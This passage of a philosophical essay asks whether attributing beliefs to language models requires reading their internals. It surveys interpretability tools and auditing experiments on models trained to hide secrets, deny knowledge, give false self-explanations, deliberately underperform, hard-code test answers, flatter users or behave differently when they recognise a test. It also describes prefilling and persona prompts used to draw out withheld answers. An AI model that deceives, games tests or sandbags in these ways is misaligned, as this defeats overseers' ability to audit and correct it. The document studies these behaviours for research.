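Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published cases are therefore successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also omit some important steps. In the experiment with opposites, the features for opposites have one crucial effect by changing where the model attends, which the graph leaves out because it treats attention as fixed. According to Neuronpedia, researchers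 from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the attribution graph work. This makes the findings less likely to be peculiar to one company's tools, though all these researchers use the same general approach.

Reconstruction errors appear in the graph as error nodes, but a transcoder can also get the right result by the wrong steps, which is harder to notice. Training rewards it for matching the MLPs' outputs with few features, not for keeping the model's steps separate. Suppose a model works out that A and B are both true, then combines this with C in a later layer. A cross-layer transcoder might instead use one feature that responds to A, B and C together and writes the result directly into the later layer. The graph would then show one step where the model takes two. Because this kind of error hides steps, it doesn't undermine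 the finding that the model goes through Texas, which the swap with California supports independently. But it could make the direct connection from Dallas to Austin look stronger than it is, so the memorised shortcut might partly be a product of the method.

More accurate tools might still not narrow the possible explanations to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions, which let them search the possible explanations systematically. Some researchers first find the part of a network that produces a behaviour and then interpret it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for a part that carries it out. Neither approach gave a unique answer. With the first, different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. With the second, several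 algorithms could match the same network, and a single algorithm could match it in more than one place.

Some of these conflicts are harmless. Suppose a network computes whether exactly one of two switches is on. One part checks that at least one switch is on and that they aren't both on. Another part checks for "first on, second off" and for the reverse. If the network outputs "yes" whenever either part does, we can remove either one without changing any output, and two researchers could each claim to have found the mechanism. A complete explanation would mention both parts. The conflict is more serious when researchers agree on the part but find several algorithms that fit it equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. The results of Méloux and colleagues make this hard to accept unless researchers adopt stricter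 tests of what counts as a match.

When several sets of beliefs fit a model's behaviour, looking inside may not settle which ones it has if several mechanisms also fit the network. Researchers may then have to choose between mechanisms instead. Evidence about internals can still rule out candidates, as it did for the *Polymer* article. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, and could be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. A researcher who accepts this judges mechanisms by nearly the same standard that Dennett used for beliefs.

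## Tests of behaviour-only methods against methods that read internals

If we judge explanations by how well they predict, we can test whether seeing a model's internals improves them. One investigator only talks to the model, another also sees its activations, and we compare how often each correctly identifies what the model believes or is trying to do. The result bears on only one of the three senses in which internals may be needed. If conversation alone reveals as much, internals aren't needed as evidence, but beliefs might still have to be internal states, and there might still be outputs that no belief explains.

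Comparing the two kinds of method requires a known answer. Nobody can look up what an ordinary model believes, so researchers usually plant the answer. They train a model to have a certain aim or piece of knowledge and to hide it, then ask people or programs that don't know the secret to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model whose hidden aim was to exploit flaws in the way training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for this aim found it. It also mentions a similar game in which black-box access (seeing only a model's inputs and outputs) wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Four teams are too few to show which methods matter, and a team that has learned the secret can't search for it again. Later studies have therefore mostly used language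 models as the investigators.

### Secrets that models deny

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. One kind gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction says. The third answers questions about health or lifestyle as though it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it. The third is the closest to everyday belief attribution, because a belief that the user is a woman would explain the advice, and the denial would then be something like a lie.

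A small language model acted as the auditor. It received a conversation and the output of one tool, and had to guess the audited model's secret. Some tools read the audited model's activations. The logit lens, for example, converts an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would probably produce next if the computation stopped there. Other tools used only text. In prefilling, the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They can also have the model write the user's next message, because it was mostly trained to keep the secret in its own replies.

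When the prompts asked for the secret directly, these two text-only methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read activations also helped the auditor in these two cases, but less. Almost no method worked for the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker result for activations by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret. Activations show what a model is computing at the moment, and a lasting belief that plays no part in the refusal may not appear in them. On ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to answer well, reading activations helped much more. So an investigator with access to activations, like one who can only talk to the model, still has to find a question that makes the model use what it knows.

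In prefilling, a tester writes the start of a model's reply and has the model continue it. Nobody can force a person to finish a sentence this way, but prefilling still uses only text input and output, so it supports the view that behaviour across a wide enough range of situations is sufficient evidence. It gives less support to asking a chatbot a question and accepting the answer.

The same experiments also show that planting a secret in a model can easily favour internal methods. In an earlier version, the researchers trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets, and reading those activations worked unrealistically well for the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated material to prevent this.

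### Fourteen hidden behaviours

AuditBench contains 56 versions of one language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours by one of four methods. Some flatter every user, for example, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

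With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which gave the model raw text to continue without the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Having the model write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and prefilling reached 51.6%. For all three methods, a second language model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same methods reached only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

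The winning tools used a second model to design their tests, while the main tools for reading activations took those activations from 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. The results therefore partly reflect how the prompts were chosen, not only whether a tool used behaviour or internals. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of tool the same prompts.

Results for internal tools depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. For models that had learned it from documents describing it and had only the milder training against confessing, five tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from example conversations.

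One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about laws that regulate AI. For one such model, the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. Features related to AI governance and criticism of governments led the investigator to ask the model about particular laws, and its answers revealed the bias. Prefilling with varied prompts succeeded 15 times.

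One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the investigator find this bias. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator therefore compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts.

An investigator can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low score may therefore reflect the investigator's reasoning as well as what the activations contain.

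### When a model explains itself falsely

A tool that reads a model's internals can look useful when it only reveals what the model would have said if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each decision came with ten facts, and a rule used between one and four of them. For example, a model might say "yes" only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned no explanations, and some learned to give false explanations that cited other facts.

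The investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict other decisions. The table gives the percentage of predictions it got right, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
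| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| A vote among simple rules that fit | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Asking the model to explain its decision was the best method when it had learned to explain itself truthfully, but was worse than not asking when it had learned to give false explanations. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to the decision, helped in all three cases. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing, which follows a computation from feature to feature, did not reliably help.

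Zhong and colleagues found out why by checking what the tools' scores depended on. Relevance patching scores mostly reflected whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule, while logit lens scores mostly reflected which fact it was, whether or not the model used it. A probe can mislead in the same way as the logit lens.

The result in the last row of the table weakens the case for reading internals. The method uses no language model and no activations. It takes rules of the right general form that agree with the ten decisions, and predicts each new case by a vote among them. When the models gave false explanations, it did almost as well as relevance patching. But it had to assume the correct form of the rule, which someone investigating an ordinary model wouldn't know.

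The advantage of reading internals also shrank as the investigator saw more decisions. With only three observed decisions, relevance patching beat the decisions alone by about ten points when explanations were missing or false. Internal readings therefore partly substituted for further observations in these experiments.

There is a mathematical limit on how much an internal reading can add. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the internal reading, X a new case and Y the model's decision about it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets:

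> 0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term is the information the internal reading carries about the decision once everything else is known, measured with natural logarithms. If it is zero, the reading can't improve accuracy. If it is 0.02, the reading can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or ten percentage points.

This is almost exactly the condition under which internals are needed as evidence, but it applies to an ideal predictor. A real investigator can benefit from reading internals even when they add no information in principle, just as a chess player can benefit from a hint although the position already determines the best move.

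### Falsehoods and errors that nobody planted

The Qwen3 models, from a Chinese developer, provide a more natural test. They often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of the models 90 questions on such subjects and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts, which they collected from an uncensored model and verified with another.

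A censored model asked to judge whether its own answers were true did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements reached similar accuracy with less compute. Anyone who can ask the model a second question could therefore have reached much the same verdict without reading its internals.

The model may only be repeating foreign sources when it calls its first answer false, so it is still unclear which of the conflicting outputs shows what it believes. The probes are some evidence against this possibility, because they had learned to recognise truth on other subjects and still classified the censored answers as false. But they could have detected only what most sources in the training text accept.

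One of the most effective ways to get better answers from these models was to drop the chat format and have the model continue a text in which a censored system refuses to answer and a speaker labelled "Unbiased AI" replies. The model may then be writing lines for a character, and characters don't always say what the model takes to be true. The facts it supplies show that the information is available to it, but that is weaker evidence that the model believes it.

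In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of unexpected outputs, mostly from real users' conversations. In one case, Google's model Gemma explained a program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers labelled "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the labels "a" and "b".

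Saying that Gemma believes the function returns values from 2 to 9 only restates its output. A better explanation is that the mistake came from the labels "max" and "min", which also predicts similar mistakes with "upper" and "lower". The researchers found those mistakes too, and they discovered all of this just by editing prompts and reading the replies.

They then tested whether tools that read a model's internals helped another model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effects of such edits. Opus read a conversation and estimated the probability that a given edit would change a given behaviour. In some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of these tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help when models from two other companies replaced Opus, or after a long automated search for better instructions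 and settings.

The tools sometimes improved Opus's predictions, for example by revealing that Gemma had memorised something, but they misled it about as often. Their output usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit had an effect.

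Karvonen and colleagues explain why similar tools had done better with planted behaviours. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, so one successful strategy with the secret-word models was to look for an active concept that the text never mentions. Natural behaviours mostly depend on something already in the prompt, which the investigator can read for herself, but she doesn't know the causal connection between it and the behaviour.

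In this study, Opus could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out steering, which Lindsey and colleagues used to confirm that Claude represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". The finding is therefore evidence against reading activations as a way to learn causes, but it doesn't show what researchers can learn by changing them.

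### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, the method was worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cite this decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) and argue that the whole field has produced almost nothing of lasting use. They describe methods that highlight the important parts of an image but gave nearly the same results when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. They also describe a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried different texts. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers took months to find the parts involved in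 one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue on theoretical grounds that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model would not need to be so large.

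This is a good argument against expecting a short, complete explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against explaining particular outputs. "It believes that Canberra is the capital" leaves out nearly everything about a model, yet it lets us predict what the model will tell a tourist. A short account of a mechanism can be useful in the same way, as when circuit tracing showed that Claude had calculated the year of a journal article rather than remembering it.

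In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott agree with their opponents that researchers should look inside models rather than rely on behaviour alone. They object to explaining models one small part at a time. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them, for example to make a model more honest. The truth directions that probes find are patterns of this kind.

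Supporters of internal tools often reply that the tools are meant to generate hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. The AI regulation case in AuditBench fits this reply, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that it generally holds. They examined four published cases in which one such tool had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training material into English but left the answers in their original languages.

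A guess about a cause needs checking because there are usually several plausible ones. For the Russian answer, a researcher could check the training material. In another of the four cases, a model chose a rhyme before writing the line, and its activations are much more direct evidence of that than the finished poem. But in that case the tool is useful for confirming a hypothesis, which isn't the use its supporters claimed for it.

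### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps can omit something that affected the answer, even though they look like excellent evidence of the model's beliefs. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint made a difference. If the written reasoning supports B without mentioning the professor, it has left out part of the explanation.

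Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that written reasoning can be unfaithful in this way. Karvonen and colleagues also found examples in more natural conversations, along with many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning. According to Cywiński and colleagues, other researchers have documented models that used leaked answers to programming tests without mentioning them.

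These findings show that a model's written explanation can be poor evidence. Researchers discovered this by comparing explanations with the answers that models give when the hint is missing. Both are behaviour, so the findings don't show that researchers need to read internals. Circuit tracing was necessary, however, to show that Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong, because the school method it described and the method it used give the same answer.

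A model's reports about itself would have special value if it had access to facts about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each model on examples of its own behaviour and another on examples of the other model's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. These results suggest that a trained self-report is like the opinion of a well-informed observer, but earlier studies had conflicting results, and two small models can't settle the question.

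### Whether behaviour should come first

Friedman and Duede conclude from their doubts about probes that researchers should begin with what models do in a wide range of contexts. They take this approach from *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), in which John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists for concentrating on circuits. Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody who studied only an ostrich feather would infer that flight exists. Biologists have to see birds flap their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute.

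Their more detailed example is a fish that finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. When two of these fish meet, each alters its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists first studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

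For a language model, the counterpart of the river is a conversation. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They also want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Renaming the labels in Gemma's program is a good example, because it would hardly have reduced the mistake from 26 cases in 30 to one if the labels had nothing to do with it.

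One of Friedman and Duede's own examples is less convincing as a way to find out about beliefs. Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as picking disposable or reusable cutlery. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models debated the subject or read about it. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this result without saying the models have beliefs.

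That is true and may be all someone needs to know before deploying a model. But it leaves open whether the models' beliefs changed or the models only accepted claims for the sake of the conversation. Until someone runs further tests, this behavioural study is no better than a probe at telling belief from acceptance.

Friedman and Duede expect methods that read internals to produce important results, though not the largest part of the explanation, and they don't want researchers to abandon them. The fish example supports their view, since scientists learned which signals to apply by watching the hunt and found the mechanism afterwards. Internal methods can also come first. In the AuditBench case, features inside the model suggested what to ask about regulation, and the answer came from conversation with the model.

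### Models that may know they are being tested

Testing a model in varied conversations is less informative if the model behaves differently when it believes it is being observed. Suppose it refuses to help with a crime in every test. It may be disposed to refuse in general, or it may refuse because it recognises the tests. More tests won't distinguish these explanations if the model recognises those too, so we would expect reading its internals to help most in such cases.

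Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, its published accounts of how it tested these models, include readings of the models' internals. Anthropic used these readings to check whether a model, without saying so, was aware of being tested, reasoned about whoever grades its answers, or had negative emotions. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, and the cards mostly present the readings with warnings about how far to trust them.

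Similar tools have failed to predict the effects of edits, which is a reason to take those warnings seriously. However, awareness of a test may be easier to detect than the cause of Gemma's mistake. If the activations indicate that the model is treating the situation as a test, and the prompt never mentions testing, then they contain something absent from the prompt, as they did when they revealed the planted secrets. Finding this would support attributing to the model the belief that it is being tested, but it wouldn't show that the model refused because of that belief.

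To find that out, researchers could steer the model away from treating the situation as a test and see whether it still refuses. If it then helps with the crime, the belief probably mattered. But steering can have side effects. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

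## Where the comparison with human psychology fails

According to the transferred argument, anyone who explains an output by a belief must accept that an internal representation with the same content helped cause the output (steps 1 and 2), and researchers identify such representations by probing and feature attribution (step 3). This assumes that a language model is enough like a person for Fodor's reasoning to apply. The likeness is doubtful in five respects, starting with what has the beliefs.

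### Network, persona or conversation

When a woman says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, we can attribute the belief only to her. A chatbot's answer comes from a network that can also write lines for a pirate or a film villain, so the belief might belong to the network or only to the character it is currently writing.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots as playing a part. Their account is mainly about networks that developers have trained only to continue text. A developer can turn such a network into a chatbot by putting a short description of a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, along with some sample dialogue, before the user's words. The network then continues the text as that assistant would. If the user asks for the capital of France, answering "Paris" is the best way to stay in character. On this account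 the network has no beliefs, not even simulated ones, although the character can appear to have them.

Suppose a network trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup tells a user that France are the world champions. A person who said this would probably believe it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the network is playing the role of a knowledgeable person in 2018, so its answer looks like an honest mistake but has a different cause.

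Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that the network settles on one character. In the game of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. It never had an object in mind, so the explanation "it said no because it was thinking of a lighthouse" would have been false even if it fitted every answer. The researchers note that a chatbot could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Many current models do write out reasoning before they reply, so the example doesn't apply to all of them.

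*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) describes the role-play account as a way to use human psychological terms "with a degree of impunity". Shevlin objects in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. A character on stage sounds angry because a real actor intends to portray anger. If the network has no mental states at all, it is unclear why attributing beliefs to its character predicts the outputs so well.

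One explanation is that the network combines patterns from human writing, much as players of the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse" draw a picture together, each seeing only a fragment of what the others drew. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early models, whose tone and personality wandered. It suits current assistants less well, because they keep a stable character while they search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. He suggests that genuine but minimal beliefs and desires might underlie the performance, but says that whether to attribute them depends on our wider theory of the mind.

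Shevlin is right that the success needs an explanation, but the explanation might be that the network tracks its character's beliefs without sharing them, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct tracks what Carla thinks is in the cup. That would require internal representations, though perhaps only ones about the character.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea for chatbots. They propose that a network first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead says that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs,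 which are tied to the memory of a conversation rather than to a model or a piece of hardware.

The same output can support a different attribution to each of these. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, falsely, that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last month. Ten messages later he asks what Australia's capital is, and the chatbot answers "Sydney".

| Possible believer | Belief that would explain "Sydney" | What else to expect |
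|---|---|---|
| The network | Canberra is the capital, but the Assistant would say "Sydney" here | If the user asks for a scene with a stubborn geographer, she says "Canberra" |
| The Assistant | Users are usually right about recent news | It accepts other users' news in other conversations |
| This conversation | The capital is now Sydney | It sends a tourist to Sydney, but a new conversation starts with Canberra |

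All three attributions could be true at once because they are about different things. Anyone can test the last one by opening a new conversation. Separating the network from the Assistant by talking is harder, since the Assistant says nearly everything a user sees.

Marks and colleagues compare a chatbot's false statement to a story character's claim that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may be mistaken too. They think that chatbots' odd mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", usually originate in the network, which corresponds to the author, rather than in the Assistant, which corresponds to the character. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, but its reply called the equation incorrect and then correct. No single belief about 3 + 5 explains that reply. Their best guess is that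 the network was simulating an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also tends to say no to simple questions of this kind.

This difference mainly affects step (1). If the Assistant is the believer, the state that helps to produce "Sydney" may have the content "the Assistant takes Sydney to be the capital", not "Sydney is the capital". A defender of the comparison can amend the step to require a state that represents the believer as believing p. There is some evidence that states representing characters affect outputs. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model before and after training that made it misbehave, and found features for several bad characters. The feature for a "toxic persona" controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. But these features represent kinds of character, so finding them does not show that the model also has a state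 for each of a character's beliefs.

Evidence from inside the network becomes more necessary if the network has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues consider a range of possibilities, from a network that is like an operating system and merely runs the Assistant to one that is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. In the second case, knowing the Assistant's beliefs would not be enough to predict what the network does. They leave the question open, but one experiment makes a perfectly neutral operating system less likely. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a message in which a user was flipping a coin to decide whether to set a probability exercise (heads) or ask for help poisoning a city's water (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the same network before its further training gave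 the two about equal chances. What look like the Assistant's preferences had therefore affected the text even when the model was writing the user's message.

### When every number is readable

Fodor could not observe mental representations directly. He inferred that people have them because he thought nothing else could explain how people reason. A researcher who has a model's weights can read every activation and, by fixing the random choices, recompute the output exactly, apart from rounding errors in some set-ups. The output "Canberra" therefore has a complete causal explanation that consists only of arithmetic, without reference to beliefs or representations.

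This weakens the reasons for accepting steps (1) and (2), because Fodor's inference now has a rival explanation that is certainly true. But that explanation is useless to a human reader. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one. Someone who checked one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to check a single token. Any explanation that people can use therefore has to be a summary, which leaves the question of whether a good summary has to mention representations.

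*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a test case from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who studied a much smaller, one-layer network trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 126 goes once round and lands on 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to answer almost all the others correctly too.

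The researchers found that it had come to treat each number as an angle. It adds two numbers by combining their angles, and then scores each possible answer c by how closely it matches:

> score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is a frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. A low frequency gives the right answer only a tiny lead over its neighbours. A high one separates the neighbours but gives high scores to some answers further away. The network adds up scores from five frequencies. Two are enough to show why this helps:

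| Candidate for 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

The network represents numbers as angles, which explains why it gets sums right that it never saw in training. A list of the multiplications behind each answer would not explain this. A purely trigonometric description, which doesn't say that an angle stands for the number 55, would explain why the network produced a certain token but not why that token is the correct sum. So describing the angles as representations adds to the explanation, even though the complete causal description is available.

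It isn't the only usable summary either. "It has learned to add modulo 113" is enough to predict the same correct answers, in fewer words and without mentioning angles. "It believes that Canberra is the capital" is the same kind of summary for a model that answers questions about Australia, and nobody has explained that model's mechanism as completely as the small network's. A defender of the transferred argument can say that Fodor posited representations to explain how people reason, and that his case never depended on their being unobservable. That seems right. But if representations are one useful summary among several, we don't have to inspect them just because they are easy to inspect.

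Complete access also makes behaviour more informative. Anyone who can run a model can return it to the exact state it was in before a question and ask again with one word changed, thousands of times, which no psychologist can do with a person. The twenty-questions test needed only a button that regenerates a reply. Users of most commercial chatbots can't read the activations, because the companies keep the weights private, so for them the difference between a model and a person is that they can repeat the conversation.

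### Single concepts and many mechanisms

The content of a belief is a structured proposition, whereas most features that researchers have found in language models are more like single concepts.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is the subject. When researchers artificially strengthened the feature, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it named the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output in a way that fits its content, but it doesn't suggest any particular belief about the bridge, since nobody would explain that answer by saying the model believed McDonald's sold the bridge as food.

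According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model knows a fact by having connections between features. It knows that Michael Jordan is a basketball player if its feature for Jordan leads to its feature for the sport. This fits what researchers saw with Dallas and Texas, but it is a problem for step (3). If beliefs are connections, a list of active features doesn't include them, and researchers looking for a belief have to study how one feature affects another.

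Connections also don't explain how a model keeps track of facts it has just read. If a prompt says that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France, the features for all four are active together, and something has to mark who goes with which country. Millière and Buckner report that on tasks of this kind, some language models add the same tag to the activations of things that belong together. In a simplified version, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" both contain the number 1 in a certain place, and those for "Anna" and "France" contain the number 2. Swapping the tags on the two countries would then put Greg in France and Anna in Italy. With four concepts and two tags, the model could represent any of the possible pairings.

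This is structure of roughly the kind Fodor wanted. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks would either fail to explain why thought is systematic or succeed only by implementing a system of symbols. Tests on artificial languages have given mixed results. According to Millière and Buckner, standard networks put familiar words into familiar structures almost perfectly but failed almost completely with new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work attributed part of this failure to quirks in how the tests represented meaning. Researchers still dispute whether the tags amount to symbols in Fodor's sense.

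Even where the content of a belief is clear, the belief may not correspond to a single cause. Beckmann and Queloz say that language models normally work on a problem by several different mechanisms at once. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude has one pathway that promotes sports in general and another that promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Suppose the first adds 2 to the score of every sport, and the second adds 3 to basketball and subtracts 1 from the rest. Basketball then gets 5 and football gets 1. Without the second pathway, they would tie at 2. In this case we can still match the belief about Jordan to the second pathway, while the first does something more like recognising what kind of answer the sentence needs.

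Othello-GPT is less tidy, since preliminary work suggests that it relies on many local rules, such as one that applies only if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a certain state. It also seems to have features that track how far the game has gone and make moves that are common late in the game more likely. The result can still be a single state that records who owns each square, and probes have found one. A person can likewise recognise a friend by her walk, her coat and her voice, and end up with a single belief that she has arrived. Step (1) holds as long as the separate mechanisms lead to a common state with the right content, but it fails for outputs where each mechanism only contributes separately to the final answer.

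The mechanisms that contribute to a model's output matter most when they conflict. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies of some networks in which one part handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to subject matter, can override it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits. Saying that the model doesn't know the first argument is valid describes its output, but leaves out that one part of the network got the form right. Explaining the reply in this case requires findings about the network's internals, because the reply depends on which mechanism had the stronger effect.

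A defender can answer that people too are more likely to accept an argument whose conclusion they already believe, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. Beckmann and Queloz think that a network's understanding still differs radically from a person's. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they have to look for simple principles, while a network can use thousands of crude rules. They don't think this difference stops a network from understanding things, but it makes it risky to assume that a model reached an answer by the short chain of beliefs that a person would have used.

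### Laws that hold across models

Fodor's argument began from generalisations about belief that hold for any person and any content. Are there similar generalisations about features that hold for any model and any content?

One candidate comes from a mechanism called an induction head, which Beckmann and Queloz describe. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again, the model should expect "Jordan" and not "Jackson". One attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". When "Michael" comes up again, a second head looks for a token with that mark and makes it more probable. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random ones:

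> For any model m and tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier in the text and A occurs again, then, other things equal, m becomes more likely to output B.

This law has the repeated letters that Fodor thought essential, and it seems to hold for many models, although the evidence for large ones comes mostly from their behaviour. But A and B stand for tokens, whatever the tokens mean, so the law would also cover a text in an invented language. Nothing in the law corresponds to one thought being a reason for another.

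Laws about content require different models to have features with the same content. Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected networks that had learned the same facts to have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, and they were largely right about single neurons. In "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of GPT-2 that had started from different random weights and found that only 1% to 5% of the neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across versions.

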